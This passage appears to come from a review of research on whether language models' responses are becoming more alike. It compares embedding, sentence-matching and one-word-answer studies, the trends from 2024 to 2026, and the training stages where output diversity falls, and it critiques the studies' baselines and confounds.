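Embeddings had no statistically significant relation to judged form. Differences in form could still affect them, because the interval allows a correlation of up to 0.34 and the test covers only the kinds of variation in these 90 pairs.

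Sentence matching seems to measure similarity in meaning better than whole-response embeddings do, but the evidence is weaker than the two correlations suggest. Their intervals overlap, and since both correlations come from the same pairs, a better test would resample the pairs and recalculate the difference between the correlations each time. Qiu and colleagues also left out the pairs with the highest and lowest embedding similarity, which probably reduced the correlation for embeddings somewhat. The annotators agreed much less about meaning than about form. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.329 for meaning and 0.606 for form.

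### A normalised score for similarity between models

Qiu and colleagues next compared 18 models on 279 Infinity-Chat prompts, with at least 30 usable responses from each model to each prompt. The measures have different scales, so the researchers calculated a normalised similarity, N, for each one:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within models)

The random distance is the average over 10,000 pairs drawn from all prompts and models. N is 1 if switching models makes no difference, and 0 if responses from different models to one prompt are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings,

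N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 = 0.906

or 0.905 from the unrounded distances.

| Measure | Within models | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole responses | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| List use | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock closing, such as "I hope this helps" | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

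Embeddings have the highest N of the 25 measures, and stock closings have the lowest. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

Responses from different models are 1.74 times as far apart as responses from one model, so an N of 0.905 does not mean that the models are 90% alike. N is close to 1 mainly because the random pairs used as its baseline usually answer different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised this kind of baseline. Replacing the baseline distance of 0.895 with their stricter one, about 0.30 between different ideas on the same prompt, lowers N to (0.30 − 0.176) / (0.30 − 0.101) = 0.62, though they used a different embedding model.

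The ranking of measures has the same weakness. Embeddings depend heavily on the prompt's topic, while stock closings barely do, so random distance is not an equally strict baseline for both. Qiu and colleagues treat N only as a relative ranking and use the raw distances to study change over time.

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

To measure whether models are growing more alike, Qiu and colleagues used 15 open models from five series: Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite. They took one model from each series for each year from 2024 to 2026.

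| Measure | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole responses | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | +3.2% |
| BLEU | +1.2% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| List use | −39.8% |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | −22.3% |
| Response length | +31.5% |
| Stock opening | +85.1% |
| Stock closing | +169.0% |

Differences between models changed significantly on 21 of the 25 measures and grew on 14 of those. Differences between responses from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of those. For example, the average difference in how common a response's words are rose from 0.138 to 0.183 between models and fell from 0.097 to 0.080 within them. These counts are poor evidence about how similar the ideas are, however, because only four of the 25 measures compare content or shared wording directly.

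It may seem odd that embeddings and sentence matching moved in opposite directions, since Qiu and colleagues used the same embedding model for both. The growing difference in length could be one reason. Suppose two responses have four sentences each, and every sentence has a best match of 0.80 in the other response, for a distance of 0.20. One model then starts adding four more sentences, whose best matches are only 0.50. Its average match falls to 0.65, while the shorter response's stays at 0.80. Qiu and colleagues combine the two directions with a harmonic mean:

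similarity = 2 × 0.80 × 0.65 / (0.80 + 0.65) = 0.72

The distance has risen to 0.28, although both models still make the same four points. The whole-response embeddings might hardly change if the extra sentences stay on topic. Those sentences add real content, so it is reasonable for sentence matching to count them, but the higher distance would not mean that the models no longer made the same main points. Repeating the comparison with responses of similar length would show how much length affects the result.

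### How the two samples differ

| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the trend | 68 open and closed models, 12 developers | 15 open models, five series |
| Responses per model and prompt | 1 | At least 30 |
| Prompts | 10 objects and 100 from Infinity-Chat | 279 from Infinity-Chat |
| Embedding model | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
| What the interval covers | Which model represents its developer | Which prompts the study used |
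| Human responses | None | None |

The two intervals account for different sources of error, and neither accounts for both. Qiu and colleagues estimate their trend from only five models a year, which make ten pairs. Their interval treats those models as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from which models were chosen. Most of the models have between seven and 14 billion parameters and are much smaller than the models behind leading chatbots. The 2026 OLMo model had also not gone through the final training stage that its 2025 predecessor completed.

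Neither study held model size constant. Wright and colleagues found that smaller models gave more diverse claims than larger ones, so an apparent trend in diversity over time could come from a change in the sizes of the models that developers release. Reasoning may also affect diversity. Qiu and colleagues turned it off in models that allow this, but many people use those models with it on.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) found signs that reasoning makes models' answers more conventional. He asked 105 models for a one-word answer in each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, and repeated each request eight times. Of 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, 22 gave more common answers with their default settings than without reasoning.

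Parikh's test removes wording and layout almost entirely and needs no embeddings. A model's score is the average of −log₂ of how often the other models gave its answers, adjusted slightly so that answers no other model gave do not score infinity. A score one point lower means that the model's answers are typically twice as common. Across 58 models from six developers, later releases tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.27, p = 0.042). But some comparisons were between large models and later small ones. When Parikh analyzed large and small models separately, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (p = 0.42).

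Answers became more conventional in four of the six lineages (GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen). Claude's answers did too at first, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score of all 105 models, at 1.00. Several fifth-generation Claude models then gave less common answers, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 scoring 1.98, though others still gave answers close to the common ones. These scores compare each model with models of every date, so they measure conformity to the whole field rather than similarity among models from the same year.

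### Where in training the similarity appears

Developers usually train a base model further in up to three stages: on example answers, on preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning, often on tasks with checkable results. Qiu and colleagues compared two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after training on examples, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The models also became more alike in sentence matching and shared wording, which did not happen in the trend across releases. Their differences in headings and in stock openings and closings grew.

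This compares only one pair of models on 263 prompts, and part of the fall may come from each model repeating itself more. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied such repetition in several versions of OLMo 3 across 15 tasks. The table gives the average embedding distance among each version's responses as a share of the base model's.

| Version | After example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
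|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

The Instruct version is the OLMo model that Qiu and colleagues compared with Tülu 3. The diversity of its answers fell sharply in preference training, the same stage in which the two models became more alike. The Think version lost most of its diversity earlier. Its example answers came from only two models, while the Instruct version's came from more sources. Developers started the Instruct version from the Think version as it stood after its first stage of training, so training on the broader examples raised diversity from 38% to 62%. Training on example answers therefore does not always reduce diversity. Some of the lost diversity was undesirable because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos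 and colleagues counted only correct answers on one programming test, less than a tenth of the drop remained.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 already repeated themselves heavily on Infinity-Chat after training on examples, and that later training stages added only a little repetition. Repeated metaphors may begin even earlier, in base models. They prompted three base models to complete a metaphor about time after the words "Sure! Happy to help." Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. The answers varied more when the prompt was a plain request to complete a metaphor.

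Fortier and colleagues conclude that training on examples can amplify such preferences but not introduce them. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect on Llama's answers, but five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to learn it.

One-word answers also change most in the first stage. In the largest OLMo model that Parikh tested, the share of answers matching the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after training on examples, then only to 58% after preference training. In Tülu 3 it rose from 5% to 22%, then fell to 19%. Preference training may make whole responses more alike without making models choose the same answer more often, perhaps by changing how they explain or expand on it.

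### Content, wording and layout

Models' answers have probably become closer in topic and general theme. Both trend studies found evidence of this using embeddings, despite using different embedding models and largely different samples. It is much less clear whether models give the same ideas more often. Sentence matching suggests that the details have diverged, one-word answers show no general trend after accounting for model size, and Wright and colleagues found several times as many different claims in GPT-5's answers as in GPT-4o's. A more direct test would be to give successive releases the same prompts and label the main ideas in their answers.

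There is little sign that different models are converging in wording. Phrases shared between models became slightly rarer, and differences in vocabulary grew. The wording of individual models may still have become less varied. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening paragraphs of news stories written by two generations of models and found less variety of grammar and word types in the newer models' paragraphs. But the older models were base models and the newer ones had received further training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of release date from that of training type.

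Models have become more alike in whether they use lists and how often they start a new paragraph, but less alike in how long their responses are and how they open and close them. A single score for "form" would combine these opposite changes.

None of this shows whether the gap between models and people has grown, because neither trend study collected human answers. Gude and colleagues did include human writing from two periods, and found that the grammar of *New York Times* opening paragraphs was almost as varied in early 2025 as in late 2023. Parikh makes only one comparison with people's ideas, using word lists that American students produced around 2004. The most common answer accounted for 69% of models' answers on average and 36% of students' first answers, and models were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. The two tasks were not quite the same, because the students listed as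 many examples as they could while the models gave one word.
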